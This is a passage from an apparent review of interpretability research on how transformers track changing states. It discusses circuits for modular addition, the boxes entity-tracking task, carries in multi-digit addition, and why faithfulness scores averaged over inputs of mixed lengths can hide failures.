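However, Zhang and colleagues compared steps within a list, while the sharing factor compares lists of different lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues' data suggest that their transformer shares much of what it learns across the steps within a list. For addition modulo 20 with chain of thought, it needed 377 training sequences for lists of 5 numbers and only 135 for lists of 30. At any one step, the 135 lists can contain at most 135 of the 400 possible pairs of a running total and a next number, or about a third. Across all 30 steps, they contain about 4,000 additions, an average of about ten for each pair. A model that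 learned each step separately would have had to infer most of the 400 sums at every step. That may be possible, since addition is very regular, but a single addition mechanism for all steps is a simpler explanation.

The low factor may instead come from the difficulty of locating the next number when lengths vary. Zhang and colleagues' work supports treating this as separate from applying the update. Some heads carry mᵢ directly to the last written state, and when the researchers blocked that connection, probes at the last position could no longer read the update. With longer sequences, the model developed a second route. Heads first collect information about the updates at the separator between the input and the written states, and later steps attend to the separator. The heads involved may therefore change with length even if the MLPs that apply the update don't.

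This would also explain why the model starts to fail on lists just beyond the lengths it was trained on. Past those lengths, the late MLPs increasingly activate neurons for the wrong states, as they would if they received the wrong update. On lists only slightly longer than those in training, though, the neurons become more accurate again in the last few steps. The final updates may be easier to find because they are next to the separator, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the effect, and they doubt that activating the right neurons is what limits the model.

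One could test this explanation by labelling each number in the input with its place in the list and each written total with the same label, so that the model only has to match labels. If finding the next number causes the low sharing factor, the factor should rise well above 1, provided that training covers all the labels. If it stays near 0.28, the model probably learns separate ways of adding. If it rises, any growth in the circuit between 8 and 64 updates should be among the heads that find the next update, and a search limited to MLPs would miss it.

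## Moving objects between boxes in pretrained language models

The models that write out each state or loop one block were all trained on state-tracking tasks. Pretrained language models can follow some changes described in ordinary sentences without such training. On the most closely studied task, they seem to gather the relevant sentences only when they reach the question, instead of updating a state as they read. If so, a long list of changes may need no more attention heads than a short one.

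### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster introduced this task in 2023. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, a prompt gives the contents of seven boxes and then 1 to 12 operations that change them. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, use a version in which each object comes before its box. A prompt in their format might read:

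> The coin is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the drum and the rope are in Box 2, the scarf is in Box 3, the knife is in Box 4, the vase is in Box 5, the shoe is in Box 6. Put the ring into Box 4. Remove the rope from Box 2. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 4. Box 4 contains the

The model should name the knife, the ring and the coin, in any order. The prompt contains one PUT, one REMOVE and one MOVE, but only two of these operations change Box 4, so this answer depends on two updates.

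Every operation names the object it affects, which makes the task easier. The last sentence about an object gives its location, so the model can look up that sentence and ignore earlier ones. Fagnou and colleagues removed this shortcut in their harder version, where every move transfers a box's contents without naming them. When operations name their objects, there are no long chains of dependencies, so the paper's lower bound gives no reason to expect more operations to need a deeper circuit.

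### The circuit for boxes that never change

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced a circuit in Llama-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Their prompts have seven boxes with one object each and no operations, so they test whether the model can look up an object, not whether it can follow changes. Working backwards from the answer, they found four groups of heads:

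| Group | Where it acts | Heads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | First mention of the queried box | 5 | Attend to the words about that box |
| Position detectors | Box label in the question | 20 | Detect where in the list the box appears |
| Position transmitters | Last token | 7 | Pass that position on |
| Value fetchers | Last token | 40 | Attend to the object there and raise its score |

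The first three groups mostly handle the object's position in the list, not its name. When Prakash and colleagues copied in the outputs of the detectors or transmitters from a prompt about other boxes, the model tended to name the object whose position in the original list matched that of the other prompt's answer.

The total of 72 counts a head once for each kind of position where it acts. Four heads appear in more than one group, so the circuit has 67 distinct heads, or about 7% of the model's 1,024. As in the indirect-object circuit, all the MLPs keep running and don't count towards the size.

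The full model and the circuit both answer 66% of prompts correctly, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven objects. This gives the circuit a faithfulness of 1.00, but the score compares two averages, so it doesn't show that the circuit and the model are right on the same prompts. The circuit is also incomplete. Without the value fetchers, the full model still answers 19% of prompts correctly and the circuit answers none, so heads outside the circuit can do some of what the value fetchers do.

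Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained further on arithmetic, gets 82% of the prompts right. Its circuit has 175 heads, counted the same way as Llama-7B's 72, even though the prompts still contain no operations. Part of this difference comes from the search. The patching scores don't determine how many heads to include, and Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before pruning. In Goat-7B, the 72-head circuit got 73% right and the 175-head circuit got 81%, so more than doubling the number of heads gained only 8 points. If someone compared circuits for few and many operations using the same loose cutoff, a difference of this size would be weak evidence that the circuit grows with the number of operations.

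### Reading the state from the last token

Tang and colleagues added operations to these prompts. They did most of their analysis on CodeLlama-13B, used the smaller Gemma-2-2B to check the PUT circuit, and used Llama-3.1-70B for longer lists of operations.

They first tested linear probes at the last token before the answer. Global probes predicted which of the seven boxes each object was in, or that it was in none. Local probes predicted only whether an object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 accuracy (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The model therefore seems to represent the contents of the queried box at that token, but not the contents of all seven.

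The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, since a local probe chooses between two answers and a global probe among eight. Most mentioned objects are also outside the queried box, so a probe that always predicts "not in the box" would do well. Tang and colleagues therefore also report that the local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were.

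The model could instead keep a running state for each box at the operations that change it. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box label in each operation to read what that box contained by then. The probes found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they named were right. The researchers probed only the last layer, so they could have missed a running state in the middle layers. Another test makes this less likely. At each box label, probes could detect whether the current sentence removed an object, but their accuracy fell to about chance when the task also included removals from earlier sentences.

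Tang and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B combine the relevant operations in parallel at the last token, unlike the fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models that compose permutations layer by layer. If the models instead applied the operations one after another across layers once they knew which box mattered, probes should read the queried box's earlier states in earlier layers and its final state in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order in either model, and they suspect that naming the objects explicitly makes running states unnecessary.

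The layer test is evidence against one-by-one processing but not against a scan, because the last token in a scan never needs to hold the earlier states in order. The evidence against a scan is the weak probe results at the operations.

Attention patterns in GPT-2 XL also look like retrieval. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, patched this model on prompts with three boxes, three objects and two moves. The heads with the largest effects were in the later layers. In the paper's example, these heads attend strongly from the end of the prompt to the destination in the queried object's last move. Two moves are too few to show whether the same heads would attend to the correct move among twelve.

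How far the results extend to many operations also depends on the choice of prompts. For the test across layers, Tang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. With no example answers in the prompt and empty boxes excluded, CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right objects in 12.6% of cases with one operation on the queried box and 2.4% with seven. Its results for long lists of operations therefore come from a small and possibly unusual set of prompts. The box format may also make models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models do far better on naturalistic stories than earlier work with boxes suggested. Models may use different attention heads for stories than for boxes.

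### Adding an object

For PUT, Tang and colleagues searched for heads in the same four groups. Each prompt had one object in the queried box from the start and one that a PUT operation added. They ran the search once for each object, which gave two circuits in CodeLlama-13B:

| Group | Initial object | Object added by PUT |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 10 | 21 |
| Position detectors | 25 | 40 |
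| Position transmitters | 26 | 20 |
| Value fetchers | 45 | 37 |
| Total | 106 | 118 |

The two circuits share a fair number of transmitters and value fetchers but very few structure readers and position detectors, so the heads that read the two kinds of sentence differ more than the heads that fetch the answer. The pattern is similar in Gemma-2-2B.

The different heads still do similar jobs. Tang and colleagues replaced one group of heads in a circuit with the corresponding group from the other, and checked whether the circuit still ranked the right object highly. The structure readers were the most interchangeable, even though the two circuits' versions share so few heads. Both circuits also pass on an object's position in nearly the same directions of the residual stream, so the value fetchers can use a position from either kind of sentence.

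Going from no PUT operations to one therefore adds heads. But the model output the full answer only 19% of the time, and usually output only the initial objects or only the added one. The researchers kept prompts where the model's first word was a correct object, so the circuits explain how it ranks one object highly but not how it lists everything in the box.

### Removing an object from every box

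REMOVE is harder to trace because the model succeeds by not naming the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a REMOVE operation. Adding the operation raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, but it raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. The removed object also fell, though by less, when the operation applied to a box other than the queried one.

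The researchers explain this with a "remove tag", a signal that the model attaches to the object's name inside the REMOVE sentence. Probes could detect the tag both at the object's name and at the box label that follows. To find out which location the model uses, they erased the directions that the probes relied on. Erasing them at the object's name in an early layer made the model name the removed object again, while erasing them at the box label made no difference.

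The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the object as removed without tying the removal to a box. This works in the original task, where each object exists only once, but it should fail when the object also belongs somewhere else. Tang and colleagues tested three such cases with 300 prompts each. In the table, "lost" is the share of prompts where the model wrongly left out the object, and "repaired" is the share of those failures corrected by erasing the tag at the layer that worked best.

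| Case | CodeLlama-13B: lost | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: lost | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMOVE names the wrong box for an object | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same object and one loses it | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| An object is removed and then put in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The first two rows fit the explanation well. The tag predicted mistakes that the original task could not reveal, and erasing it corrected most of them. In the third row, Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the predicted mistake, so it must have some way to let a later PUT override an earlier REMOVE. Its repair rate of 50% comes from at most four prompts. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama-13B much less in this row. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to put the two operations in order, which erasing a tag can't do.

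MOVE seems to combine the other two operations. The object gets a remove tag, as in REMOVE, and the label of its new box gets a signal that the object is there, as in PUT.

### Kinds of operation or number of operations

If this account is right, the circuit may depend on which kinds of operation a prompt contains and hardly at all on how many. If one set of heads reads PUT sentences and another attaches remove tags, then with six PUTs the first set acts in six places instead of one, and only the unrolled count grows. Adding a single REMOVE could enlarge the circuit more than adding five PUTs, because it requires the second set of heads.

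This is an inference, because the PUT circuit comes from prompts with a single PUT. With six PUTs, the model may need additional heads to distinguish several objects or to order the operations.

There is no full circuit for REMOVE to compare. Tang and colleagues tested whether the tag passes on an object's position, as the heads for PUT do. When they copied activations for the whole REMOVE sentence from one prompt into another, the answer changed as predicted in at most about 15% of cases. So they know where the tag is, but not which heads use it to lower the object's score.

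An experiment would have to separate the number of operations from their kinds. In Tang and colleagues' main dataset, each operation is equally likely to be a PUT, a REMOVE or a MOVE, so about a third of prompts with one operation contain a REMOVE, compared with about 99% of prompts with twelve. A head that matters only for REMOVE has a larger average effect on the longer prompts, so a search with a fixed cutoff might keep it for those prompts and drop it for the short ones. The circuit would then appear to grow because there were more operations, when it actually grew because more prompts contained a REMOVE. Comparing prompts that have one PUT with prompts that have six PUTs would avoid this.

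### The same heads with a weaker signal

Accuracy falls as the number of operations grows, even in the largest of these models. With two example answers in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gets 91.3% of answers right after one operation on the queried box and 57.3% after seven. One possible explanation is that the same heads receive a weaker signal on longer lists, without any new components being involved.

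Tang and colleagues found a signal that behaves like this. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the box label were steadily less accurate for operations later in the prompt. The model marks later operations less clearly in the first place. The decline can't come from an early tag fading as more operations follow, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Later operations also have more text before them, so the number of operations may not be the only cause of the decline.

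For REMOVE, though, the model uses the tag at the object's name, not the signal at the box label. That tag stayed easy to read throughout the prompt, and erasing it worked about equally well wherever the operation came, so the declining signal at the box label doesn't explain mistakes with REMOVE. For PUT, the model does use a signal at the box label, and erasing it worked less well in the middle of the prompt than near the ends. But most of those failures came from also losing other objects in the box, so they don't clearly show that the signal was weaker.

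If a signal does weaken, the smallest circuit can grow even though the model uses the same parts. In an invented example, the model scores the correct object 4 points above the next one after two operations, but only 0.8 points above it after twelve. Ablating everything outside a 70-head circuit reduces this lead by 1 point at both lengths. The full model is right both times, but the circuit is right only after two operations. A search for the smallest circuit that answers correctly would have to add heads for the longer prompt, perhaps heads that make the same small contribution at both lengths.

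Researchers could test this by copying the vectors for an operation from a short prompt into the matching sentence of a long one. If the 70 heads then give the right answer again, the weak signal was the problem. If they still fail, handling the longer prompt probably requires something the circuit lacks.

### More objects and a different mix of mechanisms

The clearest evidence that a signal weakens comes from prompts in which nothing changes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve one item from a list of groups, such as objects and their boxes. They describe three mechanisms. If the pen is in Box K, the second box in the list, the model can find the pen in these ways:

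- The positional mechanism looks for the object in the second group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the label K.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the pen itself, which the label K picked up when the model read that group.

In a normal prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the pen. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a second prompt, designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. When position caused an error there, the model often chose a neighbouring group. The other two mechanisms were more precise and compensated for much of position's imprecision.

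A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted the probability Gemma-2-2B gives each answer, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A version that always picked the item at the indicated position scored 0.44, lower than one that treated all items as equally likely.

In the two models where they varied the number of groups from 3 to 20, position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the list grew. They also added filler sentences to the shorter lists until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The pattern barely changed, so it depends mainly on the number of groups rather than the length of the text. Tang and colleagues did not run this control with their probes.

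This could make the smallest circuit grow. With three boxes, the heads that handle position may be enough, so a search could drop the others without affecting the answer, but with 20 boxes it would have to keep them. The circuit might also need to include earlier layers. When a prompt mentions the object before its box, the model falls back mainly on the reflexive mechanism, whose pointers matter in layers 6 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whereas the positional signals matter in layers 12 to 19. The full model may run all three mechanisms at every length. A completeness test on short lists could check this by removing the positional heads and seeing whether the others take over.

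Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched whole vectors, so their results don't show how many heads each mechanism uses. Adding a group to a list also differs from changing a state, although PUT combines the two, since each PUT changes a box's contents by introducing a new object. Seven initial objects and twelve PUTs make 19 objects, well within the range where the mix of mechanisms shifts. An experiment that adds only PUTs would therefore avoid mixing kinds of operation but would increase the number of objects as well as updates. Moving the same few objects back and forth would keep both the kind of operation and the number of objects fixed.

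## Adding numbers of different lengths in Gemma-2-2B

Sun compared circuits for short and long inputs, which none of the experiments with boxes did. The task was addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 combinations of short and long numbers. Different edges mattered for different lengths, but the results don't show whether longer numbers need more edges.

### The carry as a state

In column addition, the carry is a state that passes from right to left. If tᵢ is the sum of the digits in column i and cᵢ is the carry into that column, then

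answer digit = (tᵢ + cᵢ) modulo 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

When two numbers are added, the carry is always 0 or 1, and each column updates it in one of three ways. Digits that sum to 8 or less set the carry to 0, digits that sum to 10 or more set it to 1, and digits that sum to 9 leave it unchanged. In 147 + 255, the units set the carry to 1 and the tens leave it at 1, so the answer starts with 4 instead of 3.

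Tracking a carry is easier than tracking a light switch, because most columns determine the carry regardless of what came before. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to the right that doesn't sum to 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9, so with random digits the neighbouring column alone determines the carry about 90% of the time. Adding two eight-digit numbers therefore rarely involves a long chain of updates, and the length of the numbers is a poor measure of how many updates an answer depends on.

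A model also doesn't need to process the columns in order. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column with a single quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the one after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds in 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. In the model's last layer, activations for columns with the same digit sum are arranged smoothly by Φ, and mistakes tend to lie between the regions for neighbouring digits. This doesn't show how the model computes Φ, but one attention head could in principle add up all the terms at once. Longer chains would then require more precision, not more components. When two numbers have three columns in a row that sum to 9, Φ is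 0.999, and raising the last digit by 1 makes it exactly 1.

Some models barely look ahead when they add. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, an older relative of Gemma-2-2B. Both write the highest digit first, before working out the lower ones. When adding three-digit numbers, they usually got the first digit right if the tens column settled the carry, but struggled if the tens summed to 9. A model that looks one column ahead and otherwise guesses should get about 95% of first digits right, slightly less than Gemma-7B's 97.1% without an example in the prompt. The paper puts the figure for this rule at 97.4% because it treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. If Gemma-2-2B works similarly, each answer digit depends on about two columns however long the numbers are, so longer chains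 of carries don't require a larger circuit.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Llama-3-8B can write a three-digit answer as a single token, and *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found that the model has largely separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. A three-digit answer presumably uses neurons that a one-digit answer doesn't need, but counting whole MLPs would miss this difference. Gemma 2 models write one digit per token, so they can use the same neurons for each digit in turn.

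It is also hard to tell whether a model represents a carry at all. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a test that seemed to locate the carry in a model's middle layers, but the carry was perfectly correlated with the answer's tens digit in the test examples. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) provides clearer evidence from a small transformer trained on multiplication, where patching confirmed that the model uses its representation of the carry.

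### Sixty-four soft circuits

Sun labels each subtask by the number of digits in the two numbers, so (8, 2) means an eight-digit number plus a two-digit number. Both range from 1 to 8, which gives 64 subtasks. The model's graph has more than 79,000 edges. Instead of choosing some of them as the circuit, Sun gives every edge e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(M without e) − L(M)]

L measures the model's error, so c(e) is the damage from ablating that edge alone. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. To ablate an edge, Sun replaces its value with the value from another problem in the same subtask. Sun measures the damage as the change in the model's predictions, summed over the answer's tokens, with the correct earlier digits supplied each time. Ablating every edge separately would take too long, so Sun estimates the scores from gradients. The scores don't distinguish token positions,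 so an edge's helpful effect at one digit can cancel its harmful effect at another, as Haklay and colleagues describe.

To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (N · (N² − 1))

where d is the difference between an edge's two ranks and N is the number of edges. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With four edges, exchanging the top two gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

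Sun groups subtasks into families whose correlations reach a chosen threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one family, which suggests that they have many important edges in common. Between 0.5 and 0.53, subtasks with a longer first number separate from those with a longer second number. At 0.6 there are roughly five families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Both numbers have the same length | (7, 7) |
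| The lengths differ by one digit | (6, 7) |
| The first number is longer | (8, 2) |
| The second number is longer | (2, 7) |
| The second number has one digit | (8, 1) |

Accuracy, measured on 1,000 problems per subtask, also shifts between families. It falls steeply from (6, 6) to (6, 7). Swapping the two numbers can change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the model generally does better when the longer number comes first. Within a family, accuracy declines smoothly as the numbers get longer.

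Sun attributes the smooth decline to errors that compound as the model reuses a step for adding single digits. The evidence is that a curve of the form b − c · 0.95^(ax), where x is the number of digits, fits two of the families almost perfectly. The 0.95 is meant to represent the accuracy of one step, but a can take any value, so the curve can fit almost any rate of decline. The curve also has three adjustable parameters, and each of these families has only eight subtasks to fit. The fit shows that accuracy changes smoothly, but it is weak evidence that the model repeats a step.

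The families depend more on the difference in length than on length itself. For example, (7, 7) and (8, 8) are in the same family, while (6, 6) and (6, 7) are not. The model may have different ways of lining up the digits. When both numbers have the same length, their first digits belong together, but otherwise the model has to compute the offset. Different heads could line up the digits in these two cases even if the same MLPs add them. This explanation is more likely than one in which the circuit mainly gains parts as columns are added, because then we would expect short sums to form one family and long sums another.

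The exact boundaries are somewhat uncertain. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that circuits from the same gradient method changed substantially across new samples of the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem. Sun doesn't report how strongly two soft circuits for the same arithmetic subtask correlate, so it's unclear how far below 1 a correlation must be to indicate a real difference. But noise alone probably wouldn't sort 64 subtasks by difference in length.

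### A changed circuit and a larger one

A rank correlation doesn't measure a circuit's size, and it isn't very sensitive to the edges that would make up a small circuit. If two soft circuits rank all 79,000 edges in the same order, except that the top 200 in one are at the bottom in the other, their correlation is still 0.985, because the other 78,800 edges hardly move. Conversely, two subtasks could depend on the same 200 edges and have a low correlation because the remaining edges, which barely matter, are in a different order.

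Sun also builds ordinary circuits by keeping the top 200 components in each soft circuit. Circuits from the same family share many components, which is better evidence of reuse than the correlations are. But this method makes every circuit the same size, and Sun doesn't report how faithful any of them is.

Suppose short sums need 150 edges and long sums need those same 150 plus 450 others (invented numbers). Cutting both circuits off at 200 edges adds 50 unnecessary edges to the first and removes 400 necessary ones from the second. If the 450 additional edges have the highest scores on long sums, the two lists may hardly overlap, and the circuit appears to have changed completely when it has grown. If both kinds of sum need 150 edges but share only 50, the circuit has changed without growing. These two cases could produce similar pairs of 200-edge lists. Distinguishing them would require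 the same test as for modular addition, running the smallest circuit for each subtask on the others.

Even a larger circuit at the same faithfulness might not involve a new mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in the prompt, using tokens that ranged from common to rare. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, although copying a rare token takes no more steps than copying a common one.

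Makou and colleagues then tested the circuits on tokens of other frequencies. The edges specific to one frequency range also helped in the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search had found different versions of the same mechanism. As a check, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected separate mechanisms in those models. Their circuits don't distinguish token positions, so they could have missed differences at that level.

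Sun's overall measure, circuit stability, averages the correlations between subtasks, weighted by how often each subtask occurs, so rare long sums count for little.

### Boolean expressions and chain of thought

In Sun's second case, phi-1.5 evaluates expressions such as "not not True". Its developers say the model has 1.3 billion parameters, while Sun says 1.5 billion. When "not" is the only operator, this is the light-switch problem, and each "not" is one flip. The expressions have up to nine words, so they can contain up to eight flips. Sun computes soft circuits for different lengths but reports only their average similarity, which doesn't show how the circuit for two flips compares with the one for eight.

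Sun does compare the soft circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and they differ significantly. Writing "not (not True)" instead of "not not True" adds tokens but doesn't change the number of flips or the correct answer. Adding parentheses also lowers accuracy by 40% and tends to reverse the model's answer. A circuit can therefore change with the format of the input even when the number of updates stays the same.

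When expressions also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The soft circuits differ here too, and accuracy stays roughly stable. Sun argues that a model should use different circuits in this case, so low similarity doesn't always indicate poor generalization.

The third case involves chain of thought, but not state tracking. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge whether statements about sports are plausible. Sun divides the statements at random into five groups and compares the groups' soft circuits. The circuits are significantly more similar when the models write out their reasoning, and Sun suggests that chain of thought makes models more likely to reuse components.

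But because the groups are random, the comparison mostly measures how much the scores vary between samples, as Sun acknowledges. Written reasoning also gives each score more tokens to average over, which could make the scores steadier without any additional reuse. Zhang and colleagues compared the steps themselves and found that the same MLPs matter at successive steps, which is more direct evidence of reuse.

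### Heads shared between tasks

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, examined whether a model can learn to add longer numbers from a related task. They trained transformers with 6 layers and 6 heads per layer on numbers of up to 16 digits, written lowest digit first. This order makes addition easier because a model can work out the carry from the digits in the previous column and the answer digit it just wrote. For example, if a column's digits sum to 9 and its answer digit is 0, a carry must have come in, so another goes out.

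Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. Models also trained on subtraction with up to 32 digits could often add numbers of that length too. Training on two simplified versions of addition, one that ignored carries and one that only marked where they occur, had a similar effect. Copying the first number, a task with equally long inputs but no arithmetic, didn't help. The results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

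To compare the mechanisms, Cai and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell, which gave each task a map of 36 numbers, one per head. The maps for addition and the related task were usually more alike at points in training where addition handled long numbers nearly as well as the related task did. The copying task showed no such relationship.

This fits the idea that addition can use heads that learned to handle long inputs for another task, but it doesn't show that sharing heads causes the improvement. The measurement could also produce part of the relationship. If a model can't add numbers of the tested length at all, ablating a head can't lower its accuracy, so its ablation map for addition will be nearly blank and will differ from the map for a task it can do.

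The maps compare tasks, not lengths, and Cai and colleagues don't count the heads needed for each length. Addition and subtraction might share the same 10 heads for both 16 and 32 digits. They might instead share 10 heads for 16 digits and 20 for 32, so the circuit would grow even though both tasks used the same heads at each length.

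## What scores averaged over mixed lengths can show

Sun's stability measure gives little weight to rare long sums, and an ordinary faithfulness score has the same weakness when test inputs vary in length. If most inputs are short, a circuit can score well and still fail on the long ones. A single high score therefore doesn't show that the parts that track 4 swaps can also track 40.

### Three averages that hide a failure

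The three examples below use invented numbers. Suppose first that nine tenths of the test inputs have 4 swaps and one tenth have 40. The circuit has a faithfulness of 1 on the short inputs and 0 on the long ones, so the mean is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

A circuit that fails on 40 swaps can have the same mean score as one that scores 0.9 on every input. A search for the smallest circuit with a mean of 0.9 will select the one that fails if it is smaller.

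The same thing can happen within a single input if the output has several tokens. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a model with about 58 million parameters to edit strings, and looked for a separate circuit for each kind of edit. One edit, "swap", exchanges the first and last items and leaves the rest alone. On the swap task, the circuit for plain copying had a faithfulness of 0.64 over all output tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different results. Likewise, a score averaged over one sequence from Li and colleagues' permutation models mixes every length up to the full length of the sequence.

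The second example has equal numbers of short and long inputs, but the full model is less confident on the long ones:

| | 4 swaps | 40 swaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Circuit divided by model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging the two ratios gives 0.5, while dividing the two averages gives 2.5/3, or 0.83. The first method counts every input equally, while the second weights each input by the full model's logit difference, so inputs where that difference is small count least. Wang and colleagues' measure, the gap between the two averages, would be 0.5 here. That is close to the 0.46 they report for their 26-head circuit, even though the circuit in this example recovers nothing on half of the inputs.

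Averaging ratios has its own problem when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.3, the ratio is 3, and one such input can offset several failures. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran into a version of this. Their score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. On one set of prompts about coloured boxes, Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same logit difference with and without ablation, so the denominator nearly vanished. A circuit from another set of prompts scored 2.49 there, and the researchers excluded the comparison.

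With this formula, the score also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the model and 3 for the circuit. If it is 0 for the fully ablated model, the circuit scores 0.6, but if it is 2, the same circuit scores 0.33. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned about this kind of sensitivity in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Mondorf and colleagues cite that paper when reporting a similar result. Replacing activations with zeros gave them less faithful circuits than replacing them with averages, and the two methods selected noticeably different neurons. If the ablated model also behaves differently on short and long lists, an average over lengths combines scores that have different zero points.

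In the third example, a circuit scores 1.4 on 4 swaps and 0.6 on 40, so its mean is 1, the same as a perfect circuit's. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) identifies heads in Qwen3-4B that could push a circuit's score above 1 if they were left out. The paper's prompts pair sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. A group of 24 heads makes the model less likely to choose whichever label came last. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the model's preference for the correct label by 1.39 nats (natural-log units), nearly tripling it, while doing the same to 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

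A circuit without those 24 heads could therefore outscore the intact model but be a poor account of that model. With the heads removed, the model favours the most recent label. Gao and Gao also show how little an average can reveal. Changing the order of the labelled examples left the mean preference unchanged but moved the preference by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

Averaging each score's distance from 1 stops errors from cancelling, and gives 0.4 in the third example. The divergence-based score that Khadka uses can't exceed 1, because a KL divergence is never negative. Haklay and colleagues report both an ordinary ratio and how often the circuit and the model choose the same final token. All of these measures can still hide a rare length on which the circuit fails.

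### What a high average guarantees

An average is still informative if no score can exceed 1. Suppose the mean over all inputs is A and a share p of them are long. Even if the circuit is perfect on all the others, its mean score on the long inputs must be at least

1 − (1 − A)/p

If a tenth of the inputs are long, their average score could be as low as 0 when the overall mean is 0.9, 0.5 when it is 0.95, and 0.9 when it is 0.99. If the test set contains twelve lengths in equal numbers and the overall mean is 0.95, the average score at each length must be at least 0.4.

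If scores must lie between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.9 implies that at most a fifth of the inputs score below 0.5. The average can then support the claim that a small circuit is enough for most of the inputs in that mix. These bounds don't apply to scores like those of Rai and colleagues, because 125 of the 817 values they report are below 0 or above 1.

### Removing the circuit at different lengths

A circuit can score perfectly on a completeness test at every length while missing half the components that long lists need. This can happen with the test that Korznikov and colleagues use, because it only checks how badly the model does without the circuit. The idealised scan, for example, needs 6 components for 8 updates and 12 for 64. Removing the first 6 breaks the model on 8 updates. It also breaks the model on 64, because layers 4 to 6 no longer receive groups of eight to combine.

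If there are many possible answers, removing the six components of the circuit found on 8 updates lowers the probability of the right answer almost to zero at both lengths. This shows that the model needs those six components, but not that they are enough, and in fact the circuit lacks half of the components needed for 64 updates.

Wang and colleagues' test is stricter, because it compares the circuit with the full model after removing any subset of the circuit from both. In the scan, removing the entire circuit gives a gap of about zero at 64 updates, since both sides are then close to chance. But the test also includes the case where nothing is removed, and there the gap is large, because the full model is right while the circuit is close to chance. The test would therefore detect the missing layers, but only if the researcher calculates the gap for 64 updates separately. In a set where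 nearly all lists have 8 updates, the average gap could still be small.

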